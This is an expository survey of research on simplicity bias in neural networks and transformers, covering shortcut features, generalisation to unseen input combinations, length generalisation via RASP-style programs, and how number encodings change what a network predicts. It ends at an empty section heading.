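Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, meaning they give the same answer to every input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that read seven binary digits and answer yes or no. Seven digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 127, so "odd" is one of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions such a network can compute.

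The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 answers in order and checked how far a standard method could compress the list. The list for "odd" alternates between no and yes, so it compresses very well. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 labels, and a learner that picked one at random would be right half the time on the test inputs. The trained networks did much better than that on simple targets but poorly on very complex ones.

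Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, networks of the same design made many more errors on simple targets. This is good evidence that the bias explains the networks' success. Gradient descent seems to contribute little to the bias. When they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data, each function came up about as often as it did after training.

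### Likelier one by one, or likelier overall

"Simple functions are likelier" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that any particular simple function is likelier than any particular complex one. This held even with the wider range of initial weights, where the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It can also mean that a network with random weights will probably compute a simple function. This was false with the wider range, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

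A network can be less likely to compute any particular complex function than any particular simple one, yet more likely to compute a complex function overall. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose each extra bit makes a particular function less likely by a factor of only 1.41, the square root of 2. A particular 30-bit function is then 1,024 times less likely than a particular 10-bit one. But there are about a million times as many 30-bit functions, so the network is about 1,000 times likelier to compute a 30-bit function than a 10-bit one.

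If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but halves the probability of each, every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this with the narrower range. Training examples then favour simplicity if the target is simple, because each label rules out about half of the complex functions, while a simple function that matches the target fits every label.

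A third meaning is that training finds functions simpler than the target. This also depended on the range of the initial weights. The function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target with the narrower range and more complex with the wider one.

### Simple patterns come first

Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), measured the complexity of networks during training. They moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up every change in the network's output along the way. In networks trained on a table of electricity data, this total rose steadily throughout. Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), cite several experiments from 2017 and 2019 in which networks also learned simple patterns first.

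The order in which a network learns features matters because gradient descent changes the weights only while there is error to reduce. Once an easy feature gives the right answer on nearly every example, little error remains to push the network towards a harder feature that would also give the right answers.

### One feature out of fifty

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how extreme the preference for simple features can be. In its first dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to tell the two classes apart. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cutoff separated them. Each of the other 49 needed four cutoffs, because the classes alternated in five bands.

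To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of them at test time with values drawn without regard to class. The table gives the results for three datasets. The first two rows show how well the network's outputs separate the classes, and the last row shows accuracy. For both measures, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Simplest feature | The other 49 features | Score with the simplest randomised | Score with the other 49 randomised |
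|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, always right | Four cutoffs, always right | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Four cutoffs, always right | Six cutoffs, always right | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| One cutoff, right 95% of the time | Six cutoffs, always right | 0.50 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Raising the number of complex features from 49 to 249 made no difference in the first two datasets. Networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy with them when Shah and colleagues removed the simplest one.

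The last row is the most surprising because the networks relied on a feature that was less accurate than the alternatives, even on new cases from the training distribution. They got 98 to 100 percent of their training examples right but only about 95 percent of new ones. They had probably memorised many of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, although any of the other 49 features would have classified those examples correctly.

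Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy. Randomising the photographs didn't change their outputs, but randomising the digits scrambled them. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4 percent of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

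### Proofs for networks with two layers

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output. In their simplified data, one feature separates the classes with a single cutoff, another divides them into three bands, and the rest are noise. After training, each hidden unit's weight on the one-cutoff feature is roughly √d times its weight on the three-band feature, where d is the number of features.

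A straight boundary can separate the classes in that dataset. Tsoy and Konstantinov gave the first proof for data that no straight boundary can separate, using the same type of network, with very small initial weights. At first the hidden units hardly affect one another, and each grows exponentially at a rate that depends on how well its direction matches the data. The units that match best soon become much larger than the rest. The number of directions these units point in depends on the data and not on the number of units, so a network with many units behaves like one with only a few.

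Tsoy and Konstantinov's main example has points clustered to the north, south, east and west of a centre, with east and west in one class and north and south in the other. The theory predicts that the units will line up with those four directions and that the network will lose everything else. The last step assumes something about a network with four units that they checked by experiment but did not prove. In a simulation with 4,096 units, nearly all lined up as predicted.

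They also repeated the digits-and-photographs test with ten classes. The network identified the digits with about 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then fitted a new final layer to classify the photographs from the network's internal features. Its accuracy peaked at about 45 percent, compared with around 90 percent for a network trained on photographs alone. In one version of this test, long training made the photographs harder to classify from these features, with accuracy falling by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data.

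### How more data can change the choice

If the simplest feature is sometimes wrong, a network should have a reason to abandon it once there are enough examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when. Suppose someone has to send the labels of N examples to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can first send a rule, which takes L bits, and then whatever else the recipient needs to get the labels right. An imperfect rule wastes D bits per example on average, compared with the best possible predictions. Apart from an amount that is the same for every rule, the total cost is

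L + N·D.

Marty and colleagues propose that a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total number of bits, counting the bits needed to describe the rule and any extra bits needed to encode the examples with it. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and 0.1 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 120 bits to describe and no extra bits. With 100 examples, the shortcut totals 30 bits and the intended rule 120. With 5,000 examples, the shortcut totals 520 bits and the intended rule still 120. The totals are equal when 20 + 0.1N = 120, which gives N = 1,000.

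If "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" both get every training example right, D in the formula is zero for both, and the broader rule keeps its 13-bit advantage in the toy language no matter how many more such examples are added.

The last row of Shah and colleagues' table seems to contradict this account, but the sample may have been too small. Their noisy feature gave no information about one label in ten, which wastes 0.1 bits per example, yet the networks did not switch to a better feature. Marty and colleagues measure L by how much a network gets wrong while it is still learning a feature, which comes to at most about one bit per example. L is therefore at most about n bits for a feature that takes n examples to learn on its own, and a network that saves 0.1 bits per example by switching to it could need as many as 10n examples to offset that.

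More data can also make a network worse at new kinds of cases. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that the 120-bit intended rule needs 0.05 extra bits per example to encode them, while a 1,120-bit rule that also uses details of the background needs none. Beyond 20,000 examples, the longer rule gives a shorter total description, but it will fail wherever the background relates differently to the labels. The intended rule then gives the shortest total description only when the amount of data is between a lower and an upper limit.

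Marty and colleagues tested both switches with small images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In one group of images, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one group, so colour alone gave the right answer 75 percent of the time, while the digit's shape gave it every time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

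In the second experiment, the groups were equally large, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15 percent of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 85 percent. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 patterns for its group. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's group, work out what its colour meant, and get every label right. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the patterns instead.

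The researchers varied the noise and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The first switch came earlier when colour was less reliable, and the second came later when there were more patterns. The observed switches were gradual, probably because a network can partly use both features for a while.

The agreement is impressive, but it is partly due to how Marty and colleagues measured L. They trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, so their predictions of what a network learns from two features relied partly on how fast it learns each one alone. They also used only small networks with two hidden layers. The result therefore supports the trade-off between a rule's complexity and its errors, but it gives no way to calculate L for a large model in advance.

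### Withholding one combination of features

A different test shows whether a learner is rule-based, using as few features as possible, or exemplar-based, comparing each new case with its examples on every feature. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted it from psychology in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Suppose a learner is told that a green diamond is a "dax" and that a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps", and then has to label a green circle. Colour alone explains the labels, so a rule-based learner answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner is undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

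The Arbital numbers have the same structure. If "small" means below 20, the teacher said yes to small odd numbers, no to small even numbers (4 and 14) and no to a large even number (28). The missing combination is a large odd number, such as 23. A rule-like learner accepts 23, while an example-like learner is unsure because 23 is odd like 3 but large like 28.

To measure the difference, Dasgupta and colleagues also trained learners without the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should then call the green circle a dax, since no example links circles with feps. If adding purple circles lowers accuracy on green ones, the learner is using shape even though colour is enough.

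The researchers tried this with film reviews. The network had to judge whether a review was favourable, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84 percent of the test reviews correctly. When half the training reviews of one class contained it and none of the other class did, accuracy on reviews of the other class that contained the word fell to 30.1 percent. Image networks trained on photographs of celebrities behaved similarly. One of them correctly identified 75 percent of blond men as men when the researchers left all blond women out of the training photographs, compared with 60 percent otherwise.

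This experiment and the one finding that networks use only the simplest feature involve different kinds of simplicity, so their results need not conflict. "Film" was easier to learn than the tone of a review, so part of the drop comes from the network's reliance on an easy feature. But across pairs of features in the photographs, some drop remained after Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for how easy each feature was, so a network can rely more on easy features and still use more of them than the task requires.

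Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found instead that small transformers trained on artificial data were completely rule-like about what they had learned in training. One difference is that the artificial features were designed to be equally easy, but the experiments also used different kinds of network, and nobody has shown which difference matters. There is no general answer yet to whether trained networks are rule-like.

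### Learning from examples in a prompt

The same small transformers were completely example-like when the labelled cases appeared in the prompt instead of the training data, choosing each label equally often for the missing combination. A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-like in the same test, with colour and shape words as features and invented words as labels. A model with 1 billion parameters was almost purely example-like. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many sparse rules and that larger models learn them. In support of this, a small transformer became rule-like on cases in the prompt after training on sequences that required rule-like answers.

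In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave large language models the same information either in a prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, although there were exceptions.

A newer test suggests that size is not decisive. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models prompts about invented words. A prompt might define "-or" as the ending for big things and "-nak" as the ending for many things, then give examples of every combination of size and number except many big things. The correct form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example, which describes one big thing, answers "wug-or-um", using the ending for one thing.

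Six models strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the right one, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. The prompt states what each ending means, so this tests applying a rule more than finding one.

The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training, blocking its access to parts of the prompt to see which part determined the answer. At first the model again used the easier strategy, mainly copying the ending in the nearest example. The requested number, "many", became more important between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. The model picked the right form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it without being offered options only after about 3.6 trillion.

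### Changing the bias

What a model has already learned affects which rules are easy for it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught language models arbitrary facts with a hidden pattern, such as that in a certain novel the emblem of every European place is a crab. A model could memorise the places one by one or use the continent. All the models learned their training examples perfectly, but they extended only some patterns to new places. The best predictor of which patterns they extended was how easily a linear formula could extract the original property, such as the continent, from the model's internal state before this training. Across 70 patterns, the correlation between this measure and how well the pattern extended was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. A model's ability to recall the original fact was a poorer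 predictor.

Further training can also lead a model to combine rather than copy. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model on artificial documents containing definitions of word endings followed by questions about them, and the model began to produce the missing forms. Suppressing the parts of a smaller model that favoured copying made it copy less, but it still couldn't produce the right answer.

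Teney and colleagues changed the network's design instead. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an *activation function*. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues used a program to search for other functions. The program repeatedly trained a new network with a fixed activation function, tested the network on separate data, and adjusted the function to improve the result.

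On ordinary image classification, the program found almost nothing better than ReLU. But on arithmetic with remainders and similar tasks, a single activation function learned for 22 tasks averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU. The simplicity bias of ordinary networks therefore comes partly from the choice of ReLU, which happens to suit image classification.

Teney and colleagues also used pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. With ReLU, the network relied on the digits and was no better than chance at classifying by the photographs. With an activation function tuned for the photographs, it relied on them more, although the data and the training method were the same. The shift was partial, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. To tune the function, the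 researchers needed separate examples in which only the photograph matched the label, so they had to know in advance which feature they wanted.

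## What networks predict in a region they never saw

The Arbital examples leave out one combination of features, a large odd number. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what networks do with such missing combinations. In its setting, *generalization on the unseen*, the learner sees every case in one part of the domain, with its label, and none in the rest. The learner fits every case it has seen, and its score is its average error on the unseen part. More data from the same source couldn't help, so its answers there depend only on its bias.

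Each case is a list of inputs, each either +1 or −1. With 15 inputs there are 32,768 possible cases, few enough that researchers can train a network on every case they don't hold back.

### Rules as sums of products

Every function of such inputs equals exactly one sum of different products of inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. This sum is the function's *Fourier–Walsh expansion*, and its *degree* is the most inputs in any one product.

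To put the Arbital numbers in this form, let x0 be +1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones, and let x1 be +1 for numbers below 20 and −1 for the rest. An output of +1 means yes and −1 means no. The rule "odd" is x0, which has degree 1, and "odd and below 20" is (x0 + x1 + x0·x1 − 1)/2, which has degree 2. Both fit the seven examples and differ only on odd numbers above 20. No other function of degree 1 fits, so a learner that prefers low degree will adopt "odd" and accept 23 and 9^999, which is correct if the teacher meant all odd numbers.

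Several functions of the same degree can fit the examples, so Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure of simplicity. For each degree, they add the squares of the coefficients. They compare two functions at the highest degree where these sums differ, and the function with the smaller sum counts as simpler. For example, if x0 and x1 are always equal in training, 2·x0 and x0 + x1 give the same answers there. Their sums at degree 1 are 4 and 2, so x0 + x1 is simpler.

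By this measure, one function that fits is always simpler than all the others, because if two tied for simplest, their average would also fit and would have a smaller sum. Abbe and colleagues call the simplest one the min-degree interpolator. A plainer name is the *lowest-degree fit*.

### Two examples by hand

Suppose the target is x0·x1, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ, and the learner never sees a case where both are −1. In every case it sees, at least one input is +1, so (1 − x0)(1 − x1) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x0·x1 = x0 + x1 − 1. The right-hand side has degree 1 and is the lowest-degree fit.

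| x0 | x1 | Target, x0·x1 | Lowest-degree fit, x0 + x1 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never seen) | 1 | −3 |

The correct label in the unseen case is 1, but the fit gives −3, which isn't a possible label. This can happen because nothing keeps the sum between −1 and 1 outside the cases the learner saw.

The same identity helps with a majority vote among three voters, where +1 is a vote in favour. The expansion of the majority is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote against in training, one can replace x1·x2 with x1 + x2 − 1, which gives

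(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2.

The lowest-degree fit has degree 2, while the true majority function has degree 3. When voters 1 and 2 both vote against, the true majority is always −1, but the fit equals −1 + 2·x3. If voter 3 votes in favour, the fit gives 1, so one vote out of three counts as a majority. If voter 3 votes against, it gives −3, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

### Which networks find the lowest-degree fit

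Abbe and colleagues prove their main theorem for *random features models*. These networks have one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading out of it, while the weights leading into it stay at their random starting values. With d inputs, the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs in one random unit is on average proportional to 1/d^k. To build such a product, the network therefore needs outgoing weights whose sum of squares is proportional to d^k. Of all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent starting from zero finds those with the smallest sum of squares, so it replaces products of many inputs with products of fewer wherever the data allow.

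The theorem covers functions that depend on only a few inputs, in the limit as the numbers of units and inputs grow, and it requires a suitable activation function. With ReLU, the preference is weaker. In one test where x0 was always 1, a ReLU model replaced x0·x1·x2 with x1·x2, but it divided its weight equally between x0·x3·x4·x5 and x3·x4·x5.

Two further theorems cover linear networks, which have no activation function and can compute only sums of single inputs. These networks can simplify only by treating an input that never varied in training as a constant. Abbe and colleagues prove that linear networks with very small starting weights do this if they have two fully connected layers, or if they have two or more layers in which each input has its own chain of weights.

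None of the theorems covers transformers, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Abbe and colleagues gave 15 inputs to transformers in which every position can draw on every other. In each of three tests, the transformers learned a function very close to the lowest-degree fit.

In one of these tests, the target function multiplied each three neighbouring inputs around a circle and added up the products. The researchers left out from training every case in which the first three inputs were all −1. The lowest-degree fit is wrong by 8 in those cases, which make up an eighth of the total, so its average squared error over all cases is 64/8 = 8. The transformer's was 8.14. The researchers then added a penalty for giving different outputs when the same inputs came in a different order, and the error fell to 0.95. The penalty helped because the target treats all positions around the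 circle alike, while the lowest-degree fit treats the first three differently from the rest.

Other designs followed the pattern less closely. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers kept part of the larger product, as did some transformers with *causal attention*, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Abbe and colleagues trained these transformers on a product of two inputs, one of which was always 1, and tried eight placements of the two inputs in a list of 16. When the transformers had no added position information, the product kept about half of the weight (0.55 and 0.47) in two placements and at most 0.15 in the other six. When they had learned position codes, it never kept more than 0.17.

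### Changing the network to change the answer

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these tests in *Making Transformers Logical* and measured accuracy. With x0·x1 as the target, an unmodified transformer got every seen case right and every unseen case wrong, as expected from an output near −3. On the circular sum, it got 4 percent of unseen cases right. On the three-voter majority, it averaged 60 percent, but its five training runs differed widely. The lowest-degree fit would get 50 percent, because it has the right sign whenever voter 3 votes against.

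Ma and colleagues then gave the transformer a mask, a table of adjustable numbers that makes some pairs of positions interact more and others less. They set its starting values to match the structure of each task, for instance by linking the first two inputs for x0·x1. Accuracy on unseen cases rose to 100 percent for x0·x1 and the majority, and to 99 percent for the circular sum. Accuracy on x0·x1 stayed at zero when the mask started with random values, so the improvement didn't come just from adding more adjustable numbers. It also stayed at zero when they built the same pattern into the transformer's ordinary starting weights, because training erased it.

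The researchers could design the masks only because they knew which inputs interact in the target. The results are therefore good evidence that transformers can avoid the lowest-degree fit, but not that they can discover the intended rule without such help. The mask also helped less with a fourth target, a weighted sum of three products. For this target, the lowest-degree fit always gives the exact negative of the right answer in the unseen cases, with an average squared error of 19.25. The transformer's error was 14.98 without the mask and 5.44 with it.

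### The shortest program for a transformer

A function's degree is the same whatever kind of network is learning it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of simplicity made for transformers. It uses RASP-L, a version of the programming language RASP. RASP's operations match what a transformer can compute, and RASP-L is limited to operations that transformers seem able to learn. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer. Programs can't contain loops. They can compare two positions in the input or step to the next or previous one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle.

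A program can apply to inputs of any length, unlike a sum of products over 15 inputs. Programs can therefore help explain *length generalisation*, which means giving right answers for inputs longer than any in training. This is a kind of successful extrapolation, because longer inputs lie outside the support. The recursive model that evaluated nested expressions generalised in this way to traces well beyond its training limit.

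Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to achieve length generalisation when three conditions hold:

- A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do the task.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then goes wrong on other inputs.

The last condition excludes shortcuts, so the conjecture applies only when the intended program is also the shortest. In that case, according to the conjecture, a transformer will probably find it.

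One of their tasks was counting. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the transformer has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this at any length. It writes the starting number, then keeps writing the next number until it reaches the end number. Transformers trained on a range of lengths, with a maximum of 60 or more, were nearly perfect up to length 150, the longest tested. Those trained on only one length didn't extend the task to longer sequences at all.

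Other tasks followed the same pattern. Transformers that learned to copy sequences of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied sequences of 50 perfectly. A short program can do this by finding the last symbol written and copying the one that follows it in the original. This method no longer worked when there were only two symbols, because they kept repeating, and the transformers failed too. They also failed at adding decimal numbers and at *parity*, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. In both tasks, they did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

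This evidence depends partly on the researchers' judgment, because they classed a task as hard if they could find no short program for it. Their attempts to make hard tasks easier are a better test. For parity, they marked each position with a label and had the transformer write whether the count so far was odd or even, which makes each step simple to program. All transformers with training lengths of 40 or more then got perfect scores at length 50. For addition, they added similar labels and had the transformer write the last digit first, so that it could carry as people do on paper. Most runs with training lengths above 40 were then perfect on 50-digit sums, even when a carry ran through the whole number.

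### The AND task

Zhou and colleagues also designed a task for which the shortest program and the lowest-degree fit give different answers. Each case is a list of 20 inputs, this time zeros and ones, and the right answer is yes only if all 20 are ones. Half of the training cases are all ones, and the other half have a single zero among the first 15, so the last five inputs are always ones in training. In the test, the zero can appear only among those last five.

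The lowest-degree fit ignores the last five inputs because they never vary in training, so any product that includes one of them can be replaced by a smaller product. This fit would therefore output yes for every test case and be right half the time, while the transformer was right 100 percent of the time. A one-line RASP-L program gives the same answers as the transformer by checking for a zero anywhere in the list. Restricting the search to the first 15 positions would make the program longer without improving its fit.

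Here the simplest rule for a transformer is also the more cautious one, since "all 20 are ones" accepts fewer cases than "the first 15 are ones". A preference for simplicity led to a narrower concept than the data required, whereas in the Arbital example it leads to a broader one. The result counts as a success because the researchers meant all 20 inputs. If they had meant only the first 15, the same transformer would have been wrong about every test case that contained a zero.

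Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND task is a borderline case because the target depends on every input. They found something similar with a product of four inputs, one of which was always 1. When there were no other inputs, their transformer almost recovered the full product, but it returned to the lowest-degree fit once they added a few irrelevant inputs. This explanation is reasonable, though they tested it on products and not on the AND task. Zhou and colleagues also used causal attention, and Abbe and colleagues sometimes saw the preference for low degree disappear with it, so the number of irrelevant inputs may not be the only difference that matters.

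### From a conjecture to theorems

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no short program in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a precisely defined language, C-RASP. Programs in C-RASP count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. The paper extends the language so that programs can also use limited information about position, such as whether a position is odd or even.

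They prove that if a task has such a program, an idealised learner trained on long enough inputs will generalise to inputs twice as long. Among the transformers that fit every input up to the training length, this learner picks one close to the simplest, as measured by the number of layers, the size of the weights and the precision of the arithmetic. The proof works because only finitely many methods are that simple. Each wrong method makes a mistake at some length, so beyond a certain training length only correct ones remain.

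Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on 17 simple formal languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 but failed on the four. Even similar languages can fall into different groups. A C-RASP program can tell whether a string of only a's has an even length, because it can use the position of the last symbol, but no such program can tell whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's.

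The theorem doesn't say how long the training strings must be, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general. Chen and colleagues found the same obstacle for context-free grammars. They also showed that the length can be computed for C-RASP programs with one layer, where it grows at most with the square of the precision.

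Limiting the precision of the transformer's arithmetic also gives a definite length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers that round every number to one of a fixed set of values. They prove that if two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. As the two process a string, the comparison between them passes through a series of stages and never returns to an earlier one. If they can disagree, some string of length C or less reaches the stage where they do.

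This limits how late a rule like "todd" can switch. If two transformers of a given size and precision agree on every string up to length C, they also agree on all longer strings. But C grows with the size of the transformers, so a larger one can switch later, and there is no guarantee against a switch below C.

At lengths just above C, the guarantee requires an enormous number of random examples, because few strings of that length pass through all the stages. With a two-symbol alphabet and a C of 10, Henry and colleagues' bound requires about 600 times as many examples for strings of up to 10 symbols as for strings of up to 20. Their experiments also show that a transformer can learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones. This suggests that the Arbital learner could learn more by asking about one large number than by asking about many small ones.

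### Why program length matters as well as existence

A version of parity seemed to contradict the C-RASP account. For every k, a C-RASP program can recognize the concept "an even number of a's, and at most 2k of them" by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4, ..., 2k). Yet transformers had failed to extend this concept to longer strings even for moderate k, such as 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to program length in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. They prove that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the length of the shortest program. A program for "more than k a's" only has to state k, which takes about log₂ k bits, so the number of examples grows no faster than some power of k. For the restricted parity concept, they prove that every program has a length at least proportional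 to k, so the upper bound on the number of examples is exponential in k.

They tested this with identical transformers on strings two to three times as long as those in training, where guessing would score 50 percent. For "more than k a's", accuracy was at least 93.8 percent for every k they tried, up to 64. It was at least 96.8 percent when the string also had to contain more a's than b's. For restricted parity, accuracy fell from nearly perfect at k = 2 to 74.2 percent at k = 64.

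The contrast is clear, but extrapolation doesn't explain all of it. From k = 16 upward, the transformers no longer reached 100 percent on restricted parity even at the training lengths. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the number of examples for parity, so it allows for failure but doesn't prove that it must happen.

### Which measure of simplicity predicts what

Degree can't explain these successes and failures at longer lengths. For an odd number n of inputs, "all inputs are +1", "most inputs are +1" and "an even number of inputs are −1" all have degree n, the highest possible. Transformers handled unseen cases of the all-ones rule, and they extend the majority rule to longer inputs, but they fail at parity. The all-ones and majority rules can be written as short programs in the language C-RASP, while parity can't. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How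 to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as highly predictive of which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs.

The lowest-degree account works better when the number of inputs is fixed and the target depends on only a few of them. Its predictions are also more exact, such as −3 for x0·x1, and anyone can calculate them before training. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest RASP-L program for a set of training data is probably impractical. Their account is therefore most useful when someone has already written a short program for the intended task, and less useful for predicting which wrong rule a transformer will adopt.

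Both accounts explain why parity is hard. Abbe and colleagues consider a network that has to learn parity, the product of all d inputs, from cases with at most r inputs equal to −1, where r is less than d. A function of degree r or less always fits those cases. They prove that the lowest-degree fit has an average squared error greater than the square of the number of ways to choose r things from d − 1. With 15 inputs and r = 10, that is 1,001², or about a million, although every right answer is 1 or −1. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the weight on the full product shrank as r fell.

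The two accounts also agree on why writing out steps helps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proves a guarantee for transformers that learn functions made up of a few small products, and uses it to explain why step-by-step reasoning helps with high-degree targets. For parity, a running tally helps because each step combines only the previous tally and one new input. The proof assumes an idealised learner that prefers solutions whose error changes little when the weights change slightly.

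A third measure, *sensitivity*, counts how many bits of an input would change the answer if flipped one at a time. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights favour functions with low sensitivity, and reports that the preference remains after training. When inputs are long enough, almost every setting of a transformer's weights gives a function with at least one input where no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such input, because every flip changes the answer. The rule "give the value of the first bit" has none either, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The paper therefore predicts that transformers will be practically unable to learn this rule on long inputs. A preference for low degree would suggest the opposite, since the rule's degree is only 1.

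How simple a concept is also depends on how the network receives its input. "Odd" has degree 1 if a single input shows whether the number is odd. But if the network receives the number as marks scattered among blanks and has to count them, "odd" becomes parity, which has the highest possible degree and no C-RASP program.

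## How the encoding of a number changes predictions far away

A network receives a number as an encoding, a list of inputs that somebody designed, and it learns a rule about those inputs. The seven Arbital labels show how much the encoding matters. The table gives the predictions of very simple networks for four encodings, with 22 added because it is even.

| Encoding | What "odd" amounts to | 21 | 22 | −1 | 9^999 |
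|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | The last bit is 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Decimal digits, with a separate input for each digit in each place | The last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A single real value | A function that goes up and down forever | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A separate symbol for each number | A list of all the odd numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |

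In three of the rows, the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive. Many sets of weights fit the labels, so the table uses the set with the smallest sum of squares that gives a total of at least 1 for every yes and at most −1 for every no. This kind of network can't fit the labels when the input is a single real value, because 4 is a no and lies between 3 and 5, which are both yes. In that row, the network joins neighbouring examples with straight lines instead. The table also assumes that the minus sign has its own input and that there are enough inputs to represent 9^999.

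Given numbers as binary digits, the network learns exactly the rule "odd". In binary, 4 and 5 are 100 and 101, which differ only in the last bit, so that bit needs a weight of at least 2. A weight of 2 on the last bit, weights of 0 on the other bits and a constant of −1 fit all seven labels.

When numbers are encoded as decimal digits, the examples support accepting 9^999 more strongly than accepting 21. The number 9^999 ends in 9, like 19, which is a positive example. None of the seven examples ends in 1, so the only evidence about 21 comes from its tens digit, which it shares with 28, a negative example. More examples ending in 1 would correct the mistake of rejecting 21.

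When the number is encoded as a real value, the network's output falls in a straight line from 1 at 19 to −1 at 28 and never rises again, so the network rejects every number above 23. The output rises as the number decreases from 4 to 3 and keeps rising below 3, so the network accepts the even number −2 as well as −1.

When each number is a separate symbol, the examples give the network no information about any other number. Its answer for an unlabeled number depends only on the constant, which is slightly positive because there are four yeses and three noes. The network therefore accepts everything except 4, 14 and 28, but two more noes would make it reject every unlabeled number. *Exactness at Inference* makes the general point that a network can't apply a rule to a new item if it represents each item only by numbers fitted to that item.

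### Odd and even in trained networks

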